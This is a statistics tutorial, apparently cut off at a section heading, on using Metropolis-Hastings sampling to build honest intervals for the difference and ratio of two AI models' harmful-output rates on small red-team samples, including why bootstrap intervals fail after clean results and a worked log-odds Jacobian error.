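# Metropolis-Sampled Intervals for Comparing Two Models' Harmful-Output Rates on Small Red-Team Samples

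## What is being compared, and when is an interval honest?

A red-team evaluation tests an AI model's safety by sending it adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to draw out harmful answers such as bomb-making instructions or a usable scam. A person or a program then labels each answer harmful or not harmful. Developers and outside evaluators often run this test on two models and report the difference in their rates of harmful answers. The test may use only a few dozen prompts, and with so few, chance can produce a large difference between two equally safe models or hide a real one. The reported difference therefore needs an interval, which is a range of values that are plausible given the results.

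To build a Metropolis-sampled interval, an evaluator writes down a probability model of the labels, uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to draw many plausible values of the two models' harmful-output rates, and reads the interval off the draws. The procedure will give an interval for almost any data, but whether the interval is trustworthy depends on what quantity it describes and how often intervals built the same way contain the true value.

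### Why red-team samples are small

Good adversarial prompts are expensive to produce. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) built an English and Korean test of national-security risks from prompts written by expert red-teamers, and barred contributors from using AI tools. Each prompt has its own checklist of up to seven yes/no questions about what a harmful answer would reveal. The full set has 1,235 tasks, but the sample for one kind of harm can be much smaller. Only 94 tasks concern leaks of sensitive information, and only 34 of those are free of references to a particular country's people or institutions.

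Other public sets also have few prompts per category. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as having 100 prompts, ten in each of ten categories. In early 2025 Cisco tested DeepSeek R1 on 50 prompts picked at random from HarmBench, another public set, across six categories of harm. The model gave a harmful answer to every prompt. Fortune (2025) compared that 100% rate with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Fifty prompts are easily enough to detect a gap that large, but in most comparisons between well-defended models the rates are much closer.

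Expert labelling adds to the cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of 2 million dollars, or nearly 4,000 dollars a contract. Grading jailbreaks takes different expertise, but a chemist's judgement on whether a synthesis route would work is hardly cheaper. Lee and colleagues use panels of AI judges for grading, which saves money but introduces different errors.

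### Harm rates and contrasts

Suppose model A gives a harmful output on 4 of 40 prompts and model B on 0 of 40. We want to know how the models would behave on other prompts of the same kind, so we estimate each model's harm rate, the probability that its output to a prompt from a stated population is harmful. The pass rate is one minus the harm rate. The prompts that were run, with their labels, are the red-team sample, and a sample with no harmful output, like model B's, is a clean result. The observed shares, 10% and 0%, are estimates of the two harm rates.

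Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this separation in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate, the usual name for the observed share, as an estimate of a population probability that depends on the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. Two shares are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on a single attempt scores 65% if testers allow ten independent attempts and count the prompt as harmful when any attempt works. They liken comparing one model's single-attempt share with another's best-of-ten share to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Testing more prompts or reporting an interval would not fix this mismatch, because both address only sampling error.

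When the two harm rates refer to the same population and the same criterion, we can compare them in several ways, and we call each comparison a contrast. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the harm rates of models A and B. The difference is $p_A - p_B$ and the ratio is $p_A / p_B$. The odds of harm are $p/(1-p)$, the chance of a harmful output divided by the chance of a harmless one, and the odds ratio is model A's odds divided by model B's.

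Evaluators often publish pass rates instead, and the choice matters more for some contrasts than for others. For the difference it hardly matters, because

$$(1-p_A) - (1-p_B) = -(p_A - p_B).$$

The size stays the same and only the sign flips. An interval for one becomes an interval for the other by swapping the ends and changing their signs. The ratio has no such property. Here are the three contrasts for a model that passes 90% of the time and one that passes 99% of the time:

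| Contrast, first model against second | From harm rates (10%, 1%) | From pass rates (90%, 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +9 points | −9 points |
| Ratio | 10 | 0.91 |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 0.09 (one eleventh) |

A reader who sees a pass-rate ratio of 0.91 will think the models are nearly alike, even though the first is harmful ten times as often. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal when we switch from harm rates to pass rates, so it carries the same information either way, though few people find odds intuitive. Published figures show the same problem with pass-rate ratios. On image prompts involving hate, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page lists a pass rate of 0.979 for the agent and 0.931 for the older model o3. The ratio of pass rates is only 1.05, but the harm rates are 2.1% and 6.9%, so o3 is harmful more than three times as often.

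The harm scale is the natural one for safety work, and both the difference and the ratio on that scale are useful. The difference gives the number of extra harmful outputs per hundred prompts. The ratio gives the factor by which one model is worse, which may matter more when harmful outputs are rare and a deployed model answers millions of requests. In the running example, the observed difference is 10 percentage points, but the observed ratio is 4 divided by 0, which has no finite value.

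### The binomial model

To get from counts to an interval, the evaluator needs a formula for how likely the counts are at any given pair of harm rates. That formula is the likelihood. The standard choice treats each prompt as a toss of a weighted coin and gives each model a binomial distribution. With $y_A$ harmful outputs in $n_A$ prompts for model A, and likewise for B,

$$P(y_A, y_B \mid p_A, p_B) = \binom{n_A}{y_A} p_A^{y_A}(1-p_A)^{n_A-y_A} \times \binom{n_B}{y_B} p_B^{y_B}(1-p_B)^{n_B-y_B}.$$

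The bracketed terms count the ways in which the harmful outputs could fall among the prompts. For 4 in 40 against 0 in 40 the expression reduces to

$$91{,}390 \; p_A^4 (1-p_A)^{36} \times (1-p_B)^{40}.$$

If the true rates are 10% and 1%, these exact counts have probability 0.138. If both models have a 5% rate, the probability is 0.012, about a twelfth as much. So the data favour a real difference, though not overwhelmingly. Model B's lack of harmful outputs also doesn't show that its rate is near zero, because a model with a 4% rate would produce none in 40 prompts almost one time in five.

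The formula rests on three assumptions.

1. The prompts are independent. Given the harm rates, a failure on one prompt carries no information about a failure on another, and this holds across the two models as well as within each. Forty rewordings of one jailbreak would break it, and so may giving both models the same forty prompts.
2. Each model has one harm rate, and every prompt is a fresh draw from the population that defines it. Prompts may differ in difficulty. As long as testers draw them independently at random and run each once, the count is still binomial and $p$ is the average over the population.
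3. The labels are correct. Every output marked harmful is harmful, and no harmful one slips past.

All three are questionable for red-team data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 17.1% selected at least some items by random sampling and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Experts who write red-team prompts by hand try to think of attacks that will work rather than literally drawing from a population, so any claim about which population their prompts represent needs an argument.

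### From likelihood to interval

There are two traditions for turning a likelihood into an interval. In the Bayesian one, the evaluator also states a prior, a probability distribution for their belief about the harm rates before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so the total probability is one gives the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. Two default priors for a single rate recur in this work. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2), puts more weight near 0 and 1.

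With the uniform prior and 0 harmful outputs in 40, the posterior for model B's harm rate is Beta(1,41), whose mean is 2.4%. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior. The equal-tailed version leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, and for model B it runs from 0.06% to 8.6%. Given the statistical model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that model B's harm rate lies in that range.

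A confidence interval is a frequentist tool and uses no prior. A 95% level means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. These endpoints match the Wilson score interval, a closed-form formula that gives sensible results at small counts. The usual textbook formula would give 76% to 90%.

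The interval is for the underlying rate. The post describes it as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, and the lay summary of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* makes much the same common slip. A repeat score has its own sampling error, so with large samples it falls inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

### What "honest" will mean

Credible and confidence intervals mean different things, but both can be judged by their coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which an interval would contain the true value. To measure coverage by simulation, one fixes the true rates, generates many artificial samples, computes the interval for each, and counts how many intervals contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods this way, drawing 100 true rates and generating 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.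 In the simplest setting, with a single model and independent questions, Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at every size.

For safety purposes, the problem is that Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in that experiment uniformly between 0 and 1 and reported coverage averaged over all of them. Only one simulated model in twenty had a rate below 5%. An interval that never contained the true rate when it was below 5%, and always contained it when it was above, would still have average coverage of 95%. Using such an average to recommend the Bayesian interval is also a problem. When the true rates come from the same distribution that serves as the prior, a 95% credible interval must have average coverage of exactly 95%, because it holds 95% of the posterior whatever the data turn out to be. An appendix to the paper tries other distributions for the true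 rates, but it still averages coverage over each distribution.

For example, Model B produced no harmful outputs on 40 prompts, and the lower end of its interval is 0.06%. Any harmful output would raise that end. So if a model's true harm rate is 1 in 2,000 (0.05%), the equal-tailed interval with a uniform prior never contains it at this sample size. Coverage at that rate is zero, even though the method's average coverage exactly matches the nominal level. This failure is fairly benign, because the interval makes the model look slightly worse than it is. An interval whose upper end is below the true rate would be much more dangerous.

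An honest interval is one whose coverage is at least its stated level at the harm rates that matter, including low ones. When two models are compared, this condition applies to pairs of rates, such as 10% against 1% or 2% against 2%. The condition is "at least" because no ordinary method can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate. A sample of 40 has only 41 possible counts, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes. Among honest intervals, narrower is better, since a range from −100 to +100 percentage points always contains the true difference but is useless.

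### How evaluations report uncertainty now

Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, from conferences between 2018 and 2024, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers' safety tables often omit them too. The results table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists violation rates of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 on harmful chat requests, without intervals. A rate of 0.00 is much stronger evidence of a low underlying rate after 4,000 prompts than after 40.

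Official bodies have begun to ask evaluators to report uncertainty. The Canadian post proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes asked for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals in its first best-practice guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance excludes red-team testing. Such requests also tend not to specify a method. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found virtually no guidance on which interval to use with fewer than 100 items, and his own software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

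Some developers report intervals for samples this small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 95% bootstrap intervals for two automated biology evaluations, one of which has only ten target pathogens. The bootstrap recomputes a score on many samples drawn with replacement from the observed data, and the resulting interval is unreliable with so few data points.

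## Why do bootstrap intervals fail with a few dozen prompts?

An evaluator can't rerun a red-team evaluation thousands of times with fresh prompts to see how much the score varies, so with the bootstrap, the evaluator resamples the labels already collected. This relies on the labels resembling the population, so it works badly when the sample lacks a kind of output that the population includes, as is usually the case when harmful outputs are rare.

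### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes the standard two-sample procedure, which works as follows for two models with 40 labels each.

1. Draw 40 labels at random from model A's 40, with replacement, so that some labels appear several times and others not at all. This is a resample.
2. Do the same for model B, independently.
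3. Compute the contrast on the two resamples, for example the difference in the share of harmful outputs.
4. Repeat many times. Hesterberg uses 10,000 repeats.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

When labels are either harmful or not harmful, we can work out the bootstrap interval without a computer. In the running example, 4 of model A's 40 labels are harmful, so each draw is harmful with probability 0.1 and the number of harmful labels in a resample is binomial. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, use this fact to calculate the coverage of bootstrap intervals exactly. For model A, 1.5% of resamples have no harmful labels and 8.0% have at most one, so the 2.5th percentile is one. Similarly, 95.8% have at most seven and 98.5% have at most eight, so the 97.5th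 percentile is eight. Model B's labels are all harmless, so every resample has a count of zero. The interval for the difference in rates is therefore 1/40 to 8/40, or 0.025 to 0.20.

This interval excludes zero, so a reader would conclude that model A is worse. A permutation test, which Hesterberg teaches alongside the bootstrap, is less conclusive. It pools the 80 outputs, four of them harmful, and randomly splits them into two groups of 40. All four harmful outputs land in the same group 11.6% of the time, so a split this lopsided would not be very surprising if the models were equally safe. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because all its variation comes from model A. Model B's rate is zero in every resample, even though its data are compatible with a rate of several per cent.

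The bootstrap does worse for the ratio, which is undefined in all 10,000 resamples because the denominator is always zero. One common fix is to add half an event to each count, as Wang and colleagues do for the odds ratio. In the running example this gives an interval of 3.1 to 21.2. The endpoints are finite, but model B's odds are 0.5/40.5 in every resample, so the lower endpoint depends heavily on the added half. In an example from Wang and colleagues with samples of 30 and 60 and a stated level of 90%, coverage was below 90% at most pairs of rates for both the difference and the odds ratio, and it was worse for the odds ratio.

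### Why a clean result breaks the method

Resampling can't produce an event that never occurred in the data. When a model gives a clean result, all its resamples are clean too, and the interval for its harm rate is 0 to 0. That interval is wrong for any model whose true rate is above zero. The coverage of the bootstrap interval therefore can't exceed the probability of seeing at least one harmful output, which for a harm rate $p$ and $n$ prompts is

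$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a true rate of 2% and 30 prompts, a clean result occurs 54.5% of the time ($0.98^{30}$), so coverage can't exceed about 45%. Here is the ceiling at other rates and sample sizes:

| True harm rate | 30 prompts | 40 prompts | 100 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 33% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 45% | 55% | 87% | over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

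Actual coverage can be lower than this limit, because an interval from a sample with some harmful outputs may also miss the true value. Running more resamples only reduces the random noise in the percentiles and doesn't raise the limit.

The number of prompts matters less than the expected number of harmful outputs. Thirty prompts at a 2% rate and 300 prompts at a 0.2% rate both have an expected count of 0.6, and both yield no harmful outputs about 55% of the time. The ceiling on coverage doesn't reach 95% until the expected count is about three. A large benchmark can therefore have the same problem as a small one if the models are well defended.

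Bowyer and colleagues point out that the textbook interval also has zero width when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, but add that this may be rare in practice. That is reasonable for their main simulation, where the true rates are evenly spread and only 2 in 31 samples of 30 questions are all right or all wrong. In red-teaming, the rates are often close to zero, so samples with no harmful outputs are common.

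If neither model produces a harmful output in its sample, the bootstrap interval for the difference is also 0 to 0. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 1%, with 40 prompts each. There is a 30% chance that the evaluator sees no harmful outputs from either model and reports a difference of exactly zero with no uncertainty. When the true rates are equal, the same interval counts as correct, so testing on equally safe models can make the bootstrap look better than it is. In Arawjo's simulated pass/fail comparisons, the percentile bootstrap gave false alarms only 2.3% of the time, although its intervals missed the true difference far more often.

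Wang (2013), in *A note on bootstrap confidence intervals for proportions*, proved that the worst-case coverage of a percentile interval for a rate is zero at every sample size. Coverage approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero or one, where nearly every sample is all harmless or all harmful. Wang extended the result to the difference, ratio and odds ratio of two rates, and to other types of bootstrap interval.

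Zero worst-case coverage does not by itself make an interval method unusable. The equal-tailed credible interval with a uniform prior has it too, but its misses at very low rates only make a model look slightly worse than it is. A bootstrap interval of 0 to 0 makes a model look safer than it is, and this often happens when the true rate is 1% or 2%, which would matter a great deal in a deployed model.

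Econometricians have studied a related problem, in which a parameter lies on the boundary of its possible range. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), a review, lists this among the cases where the bootstrap can mislead, and a standard reference is Andrews (2000), *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*. An earlier paper, Andrews (1997), *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, considers the mean of normally distributed data when the mean is restricted to be zero or more and its true value is exactly zero. The bootstrap is incorrect there even in very large samples, but the two percentile intervals that Andrews considers contain the true value more often than their stated level. Similarly, a model whose harm rate is exactly zero never produces a harmful output, so its interval is always 0 to 0, which is correct. The problem in red-teaming comes from rates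 that are close to the boundary but not on it.

### Refinements that share the defect

Statisticians have proposed many improvements to the percentile interval, some of which address a milder problem. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples of any kind of data, and offers an expanded version that uses more extreme percentiles, roughly the 2.0th and 98.0th for a sample of 40. In the running example, this moves neither end of the interval because the counts change in whole steps. After a clean result, every percentile is still zero.

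The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap also adjusts which percentiles to use, correcting for skewness and for a bootstrap distribution that is off-centre from the observed value. The interval's ends still come from the same list of resampled values, as described in *scDC*, a paper on comparing the proportions of cell types. If the list contains only zeros, no choice of percentile will help, and the formula breaks down because the skewness adjustment becomes zero divided by zero.

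The studentized bootstrap, which Hesterberg calls the bootstrap t, rescales each resample by its own standard error. With $\hat\theta$ for the observed value, $\hat S$ for its standard error and stars for the same quantities in a resample, the evaluator computes

$$t^* = \frac{\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta}{\hat S^*}$$

for every resample, finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$, and takes the interval

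$$\left(\hat\theta - t^*_{0.975}\,\hat S,\;\; \hat\theta - t^*_{0.025}\,\hat S\right).$$

After a clean result, $\hat S$ is zero and so is every $\hat S^*$. Each $t^*$ is then zero divided by zero. Even if software substituted a number for it, multiplying that number by $\hat S$ would give an interval of zero width.

The Bayesian bootstrap seems more promising because it yields a posterior. It gives the observed labels random weights that add up to one, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, instead of resampling them. Model A's harm rate is then the total weight on its four harmful labels, so its posterior is a Beta(4,36) distribution. Model B has no harmful labels, so its posterior puts all its probability at zero. The textbook section *Bayesian bootstrap regression* explains that unobserved values get zero posterior probability.

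Rubin (1981), who introduced the method in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, wrote that both the Bayesian and the ordinary bootstrap rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that neither gives inferences free of outside assumptions. *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* quotes his main objection, that the statistical model effectively assumes the data already include every possible distinct value. If a red-team sample contains no harmful outputs, this amounts to assuming that the tested model never produces them.

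Direct calculation gives these intervals:

| Bootstrap | Difference, 4 in 40 against 0 in 40 | Harm rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.025 to 0.200 | 0 to 0 |
| BCa | 0.025 to 0.200 or 0.225, depending on how ties count | undefined |
| Studentized | 0.025 to 0.244 | undefined |
| Bayesian | 0.029 to 0.209 | 0 to 0 |

The refinements mostly change the upper end. All four intervals exclude zero, since none of them allows for uncertainty about model B.

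### Smoothing and added counts

A smoothed bootstrap draws from a continuous curve fitted to the data, so resampled values need not be exactly 0 or 1. In *Smooth bootstrap-based confidence intervals for one binomial proportion*, Wang and Hutson (2013) develop a version for one rate and for the difference between two rates, and report good coverage in simulations.

If the analyst sets the amount of smoothing in proportion to the spread of the observed labels, a clean result gets no smoothing. Arawjo's results are consistent with this. His smoothed bootstrap had the best average coverage of the bootstraps he tried on pass/fail data, but its worst-case coverage for a single model was 16.6%, the same as for the percentile, BCa and studentized versions. That is close to the 18% ceiling for ten prompts and a 2% rate, which was the lowest rate he tested. If the analyst instead fixed the amount of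 smoothing in advance, a clean result would give an interval with some width, but that width would reflect the analyst's choice.

Another repair moves the estimated rate away from zero before resampling. Wang and colleagues tried this by using the centre of the Wilson interval as the estimate, which at the 95% level amounts to adding about two harmful and two harmless outputs to the sample. Model B's estimated rate becomes 4.4%, and its resamples vary. But the same counts are added to every resample, so no resampled rate can be below 4.4%. The interval for model B is 4.4% to 15.8%, and with 40 prompts no interval from this method can contain a rate of 1% or 2%.

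Raising the confidence level doesn't help either, because a higher level adds more counts and raises the floor. With samples of 30 and 10,000 resamples, Wang and colleagues found that coverage averaged over all true rates fell from 78.6% at a stated level of 90% to 74.1% at a stated level of 99%.

*Fully specified bootstrap confidence intervals for the difference* makes a milder adjustment, using median unbiased estimates of the two rates, which are designed to be too high about as often as too low. Such an estimate can be above zero even when no sampled output was harmful, so resamples drawn from it can include harmful outputs. Like the added counts, it brings in an assumption that the labels don't supply. Forty harmless labels are compatible with many low rates, and any interval that narrows that range depends partly on a model or a prior.

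### When the bootstrap is a good choice

The bootstrap needs no prior, which is useful when a developer and an outside auditor would disagree about one. Hesterberg stresses that it also works the same way for many statistics. Red-team results are often more complicated than a yes or no. An evaluator might report the average severity of the answers, the median number of turns before a model produces a harmful answer, or the share of a checklist that a harmful answer satisfies. None of these has an obvious binomial model, but the evaluator can recompute any of them on each resample. If prompts come in families, the evaluator can resample whole families to account for the grouping.

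In a 2026 engineering post, the jobs website Indeed tested the bootstrap on a simulated model that was right 70% of the time. With one run per input, the bootstrap's coverage was 95.2% at 100 inputs, 96.0% at 200 and 95.2% at 400. BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy. With several runs per input, a normal approximation did about as well as the bootstrap, so the post recommends the bootstrap mainly for its generality.

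These results seem to conflict with Arawjo's strong advice against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but Arawjo tested different conditions, including pass rates as extreme as 2% and 98%. A model that is right 70% of the time makes about 30 errors in 100 inputs, and the chance of a sample with no errors is negligible. At a harm rate of 2%, an evaluator expects only two harmful outputs in 100 prompts and will see none 13% of the time, which alone rules out 95% coverage.

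## How does Metropolis-Hastings turn pass/fail counts into an interval?

A posterior for the two harm rates doesn't have the bootstrap's blind spot, because it gives some probability to every rate between 0 and 1, including rates above zero for model B. With uniform priors the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood. For 4 in 40 against 0 in 40, once we drop the constants, that means it is proportional to

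$$f(p_A,p_B)=p_A^{4}\,(1-p_A)^{36}\,(1-p_B)^{40}.$$

This function is easy to evaluate at a single pair of rates, but finding an interval for the difference or the ratio requires adding up the density over a region of pairs. Metropolis-Hastings replaces that calculation with a long list of sampled pairs, in which the share that falls in any region approximately equals that region's posterior probability.

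### The algorithm

Metropolis and four coauthors published the method in 1953 for physics simulations. *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications* (Hastings, 1970) extended it to a wider class of proposals and to statistics.

1. Start at any pair of rates with positive density, such as $p_A=0.10$ and $p_B=0.02$.
2. Propose a new pair by adding a random step to each rate. The steps could come from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.08 for model A and 0.04 for model B.
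3. Compute the density ratio $r = f(\text{proposed pair})/f(\text{current pair})$. If either proposed rate is below 0 or above 1, set $r$ to zero.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Move to the proposed pair if the number is less than $r$, and stay at the current pair otherwise.
5. Record the pair at which step 4 ended, whether or not it is new, and go back to step 2.

The result is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends only on the one before it. Constant factors in $f$ cancel in step 3, so the evaluator doesn't need the total area under $f$. Hastings listed this first among the method's main features because that area is often impossible to calculate for complicated models.

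Suppose the chain proposes moving model A's rate from 0.10 to 0.15 and leaves model B's alone. The density ratio is

$$r=\left(\frac{0.15}{0.10}\right)^{4}\left(\frac{0.85}{0.90}\right)^{36}=5.06\times0.128=0.65,$$

so the chain makes this move 65% of the time. It always makes the reverse move, from 0.15 to 0.10, because that ratio is 1.55. If the same proposal also moves model B's rate from 0.02 to 0.03, we multiply by $(0.97/0.98)^{40}=0.66$, and the acceptance probability falls to 0.43.

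The method has to record the current pair again after each rejection so that values appear in the list in proportion to their density. For example, a chain might have only two possible values for model A's rate, 0.10 and 0.15, and always propose the other one. If it recorded only accepted moves, it would alternate between them and each would make up half the list. With repeats, the chain stays at 0.10 for 1.55 steps on average and at 0.15 for one step. The list is then 61% 0.10 and 39% 0.15, which matches the density ratio of 0.65 between 0.15 and 0.10.

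The same numbers show why the chain settles on the posterior. Suppose the list already has the right proportions, with 65 visits near 0.15 for every 100 near 0.10. From either place, the chain is equally likely to propose a move to the other. It accepts 65 of every 100 proposals from 0.10 to 0.15, and all 65 of the corresponding proposals in the other direction. Equal numbers of moves go each way, so the proportions don't change. This property is called detailed balance. If it holds for every pair of points and the chain can reach every region, the chain's long-run proportions match the posterior, wherever it started.

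The argument assumes symmetric proposals, meaning that a step from $x$ to $x'$ is as likely as a step from $x'$ to $x$. Hastings's extension corrects for proposals that favour one direction. If $q(x'\mid x)$ is the density for proposing $x'$ from $x$, the acceptance probability becomes

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{f(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{f(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right).$$

Other acceptance rules also satisfy detailed balance. Barker's rule, from 1965, accepts a move with probability $r/(1+r)$, which is 39% for the move from 0.10 to 0.15. Hastings thought Metropolis's rule was probably better because it accepts moves more often.

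An evaluator can accidentally break the symmetry by redrawing invalid proposals until one is valid. Many proposals for Model B are negative because its rate is close to zero. Redrawing them gives a move away from the boundary a higher proposal density than the reverse move. With the step sizes above, the chain then visits rates just above zero about 28% less often than it should. Setting $r$ to zero for invalid proposals, as in step 3, avoids this.

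### From draws to a contrast

Each recorded pair gives one value of $p_A-p_B$ and one of $p_A/p_B$. The evaluator sorts each list and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of an equal-tailed 95% credible interval. With enough draws, the running example gives these results:

| Contrast | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Difference, $p_A-p_B$ | −0.2 to 21.3 percentage points |
| Ratio, $p_A/p_B$ | 0.97 to 192 |

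The percentile bootstrap gave 2.5 to 20 points for the difference. The Metropolis-Hastings interval has a similar upper end, but its lower end is just below zero because model B's rate varies from draw to draw. The ratio now has an interval too, although it is very wide. The median ratio is 6.7, and the interval's upper end comes from draws in which model B's rate is almost zero.

The two intervals always lead to the same conclusion about which model is worse. A draw has a negative difference exactly when its ratio is below one, so if the interval for the difference contains zero, the interval for the ratio contains one.

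Some guidance compares the two models' separate intervals instead of computing an interval for their difference. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which gives formulas for credible intervals on pass/fail and graded scores, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists non-overlap as the criterion for a difference. This rule is stricter than it looks, because two intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence of a difference. If model A had given 5 harmful outputs in 40 instead of 4, its interval would start at 5.6%, while model B's would end at 8.6%. The intervals would overlap, but only 1.3% of the posterior for the difference would be below zero.

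### Checking the sampler against an exact answer

Hastings advised testing a sampler on similar problems with known answers. The running example is one. With uniform priors the posteriors are Beta(5,37) for model A and Beta(1,41) for model B, and the two rates are independent. Under Beta(1,41), the probability that model B's rate exceeds some value $x$ is $(1-x)^{41}$. Averaging that over model A's posterior gives

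$$P(p_B>p_A)=\frac{\int_0^1 x^{4}(1-x)^{36}(1-x)^{41}\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^{4}(1-x)^{36}\,dx}=\frac{37\cdot38\cdot39\cdot40\cdot41}{78\cdot79\cdot80\cdot81\cdot82}\approx 0.0275.$$

About 2.75% of the posterior for the difference is below zero. A 95% equal-tailed interval cuts off only 2.5% at that end, so it just includes zero. A working sampler should reproduce the 2.75% figure, along with posterior mean harmful-output rates of 11.9% for model A and 2.4% for model B.

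Reporting only that the interval includes zero would leave out most of the result. Under this statistical model and these priors, the probability that model A has the higher harm rate is 97%. One more harmful output from model A would make the interval exclude zero, and a different prior can also change whether zero is included.

### How many draws are enough?

A sampler estimates the 2.75% from the share of its draws that are below zero, so the estimate has its own random error. With $N$ independent draws, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0275\times0.9725/N}$. To put the estimate two standard errors away from 2.5%, an evaluator needs about 17,600 draws. With far fewer, the verdict is partly a matter of luck:

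| Independent draws | Standard error of the share below zero | Runs in which the interval wrongly excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.82 points | 46% |
| 2,000 | 0.37 points | 28% |
| 4,000 | 0.26 points | 18% |
| 17,600 | 0.12 points | 2% |

The example code that Bowyer and colleagues give for comparing two models uses 2,000 draws. Two evaluators who ran it on these counts with different random seeds could easily reach opposite conclusions. Using more draws would fix this, and a computer can draw a million pairs from two Beta distributions in about a second.

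The interval stays about 21 points wide however long the sampler runs. Only more prompts or a stronger prior would narrow it.

Draws from a Markov chain are worth less than independent ones, because each is close to the one before. The effective number of draws is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 and it decays geometrically, 19 steps of the chain are worth one independent draw. Reaching 17,600 effective draws then takes about 334,000 steps.

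The effective number of draws also depends on the quantity being estimated. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) note that it is often lower for extreme percentiles than for the mean, which matters when a decision depends on whether an interval contains zero. They also give a way to put error bars on an interval's ends. With 2,000 effective draws in the running example, the method gives a 90% range of roughly −0.7 to +0.3 percentage points for the lower end. Because this range includes zero, the sign of the lower end is unreliable.

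### A silent error on the log-odds scale

Many programs sample the log-odds of harm, $\theta=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, instead of the rate itself. Log-odds can take any value, so no proposal is ever out of bounds. But equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in the rate, and the density has to allow for the stretching. The correct target on the new scale is the old density multiplied by

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p),$$

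a factor known as the Jacobian. For the move from 0.10 to 0.15 it multiplies the density ratio by $(0.15\times0.85)/(0.10\times0.90)=1.42$ and raises the acceptance probability from 0.65 to 0.92. Hastings's correction leads to the same factor if we keep the original density and treat a log-odds step as an asymmetric proposal for the rate.

If the evaluator forgets the Jacobian, the program still runs and gives no warning. This is equivalent to replacing the uniform prior with one proportional to $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which grows without bound near 0 and 1. Model A's posterior becomes Beta(4,36), which is wrong but looks reasonable. Model B's becomes proportional to $(1-p)^{39}/p$, which has infinite area near zero, so a sample with no harmful outputs has no proper posterior.

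The chain has no probability distribution to converge to. As model B's log-odds fall, $(1-p)^{40}$ approaches one, and so does the density ratio. The algorithm then accepts almost every move in either direction, and the chain wanders further and further down. After 10,000 steps with a standard deviation of one, the log-odds will typically have fallen by about 70, to a harm rate around $10^{-30}$.

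| | With the Jacobian | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's posterior mean | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Model B's posterior | Beta(1,41), mean 2.4% | none; the chain drifts towards zero |
| Share of the difference below zero | 2.75% | shrinks towards zero |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.2 to 21.3 points | approaches 2.9 to 20.9 points |

The faulty interval for the difference looks plausible. Once model B's rate is practically zero in every draw, the difference is just model A's rate, which is stable. The interval approaches the one that the Bayesian bootstrap gave, for the same reason. An evaluator who checks convergence only for the difference may miss the problem and report a clear result that the data don't support. The drift is visible in model B's log-odds and in the ratio, so those need checking too.

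Stan, a widely used sampling program, adds the Jacobian correction automatically when the user declares a parameter as a rate between 0 and 1. The evaluator needs no correction if they state the prior directly on the log-odds scale, as in most regression models.

### Has the chain settled?

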